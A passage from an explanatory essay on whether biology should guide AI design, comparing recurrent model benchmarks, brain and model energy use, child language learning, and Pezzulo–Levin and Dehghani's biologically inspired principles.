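The last step still adds 7 to 10 points on these tests, a real gain if others can reproduce it. But an ordinary transformer is easier to beat than another network that reuses its layers. On DROP, a reading test, HRM scored 82.2 percent and the transformer 75.3 percent, while another recurrent design, RINS, scored 79.9 percent. Much of HRM's advantage on that test therefore seems to come from repeated processing in general.

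Independent evidence is incomplete. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) tests a two-level design in which both levels share one network, with size and training budget held fixed. Adding the second level changed six benchmark results by more than a point, three for the better and three for the worse, and substantially lowered a mathematics score. The version with separate networks, which is closer to Sapient's design, was still under evaluation.

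### Efficiency and the wider case for biology

Supporters of brain-inspired AI can reply that such models borrow very little from biology. In 2023, Anthony Zador and more than 20 co-authors, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, published a research programme called *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. They called for shared simulators and more researchers trained in both neuroscience and AI. They also proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match the skills of its living counterpart, such as a beaver's ability to build a dam. By Moravec's reasoning, the study of animals is most likely to help with skills like these, which evolved long ago.

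The brain's low energy use provides another argument. Dehghani and Levin assume 10^11 neurons that each fire once a second and use 10^-10 joules each time, plus 10^15 synapses that use 10^-14 joules per signal:

10^11 × 10^-10 + 10^15 × 10^-14 = 10 + 10 = 20 watts

At that rate, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. Zador and his co-authors estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run about 285 brains for that long. The comparison is not quite fair, because millions of people can use one trained model and the figure for the brain leaves out the energy used in evolution. Still, it shows that far more efficient hardware is possible. Engineers have tried to imitate the brain's efficiency with chips such as IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, whose artificial neurons send signals only when necessary.

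Children also learn language from much less data than language models do. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition for language models trained on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. GPT-6 Astra trained on at least 100,000 times as many tokens. The comparison is inexact because Astra knows far more facts than a child, while a child also learns from sight and touch and inherits a brain that is ready to learn. Still, the gap is good evidence that a better way to learn language exists, and the brain is an obvious place to look for it. But an engineer could close part of the gap with a method that no animal uses, as Sapient's changes to training suggest.

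Some researchers think AI has copied the wrong part of biology. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, point out that living things solved problems long before they had brains. Tadpoles with eyes transplanted to their tails can learn to use them, even though the new nerves connect to the spinal cord. In newts with abnormally large cells, fewer cells form each kidney tubule, and the tubule still comes out the right shape. Pezzulo and Levin want machines to have similar flexibility. They propose five principles:

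- Parts at every scale pursue goals of their own.
- The system grows by assembling active parts.
- It keeps rebuilding its abilities.
- It makes use of its body's physical limits.
- Constant signalling lets the parts organise themselves and lets larger goals direct them.

These principles are a research direction, and the tadpole results are not evidence that a machine built on them would outperform a language model. Levin's laboratory receives funding from a company that works on biologically inspired AI, as the paper discloses.

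Dehghani (2017), in *Design of the Artificial*, comes closer to claiming that biology is necessary. He argues that general intelligence depends on the layered, context-sensitive organisation of living things, and that imitating neural networks alone will not produce it. To show the power of trial and error, he borrows Ashby's example of finding the right setting for 1,000 switches. Testing complete combinations would take about 10^301 seconds, testing the switches one after another about 500, and testing them all at once, each independently, about one.

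The saving comes from feedback on each switch, as it would have in Hinton and Nowlan's model. An engineer can arrange such feedback without copying an organism. Dehghani's later paper with Levin makes the weaker claim that "biology should inspire, not constrain, AI design", which fits the evidence better.
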